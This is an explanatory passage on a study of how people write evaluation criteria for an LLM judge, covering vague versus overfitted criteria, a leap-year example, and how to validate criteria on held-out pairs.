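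A vague criterion leaves the decision to the judge. Some participants asked only which summary was best, while others wrote criteria too specific to their example to work on other texts. For the 1900 question, "prefer the correct answer" helps only if the judge knows the full leap-year rule, while "prefer the response that gives 365" would produce the wrong result for the year 2000. A better criterion would include the full rule and specify that a response with the wrong number of days loses, however good its explanation is.

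Participants also misunderstood what the tool would do with their instructions. In pairwise mode, some told the judge to review each summary independently, even though that mode compares them. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users more of the prompt the judge receives.

The study shows that people can use this method and that some found it clear and easy to control, but not that their criteria produced more correct verdicts. A developer can test this by writing a criterion with one set of pairs and checking it on another, against choices that people made without seeing the judge's verdicts. A criterion that worked only because it fitted the first set would do worse on the second.
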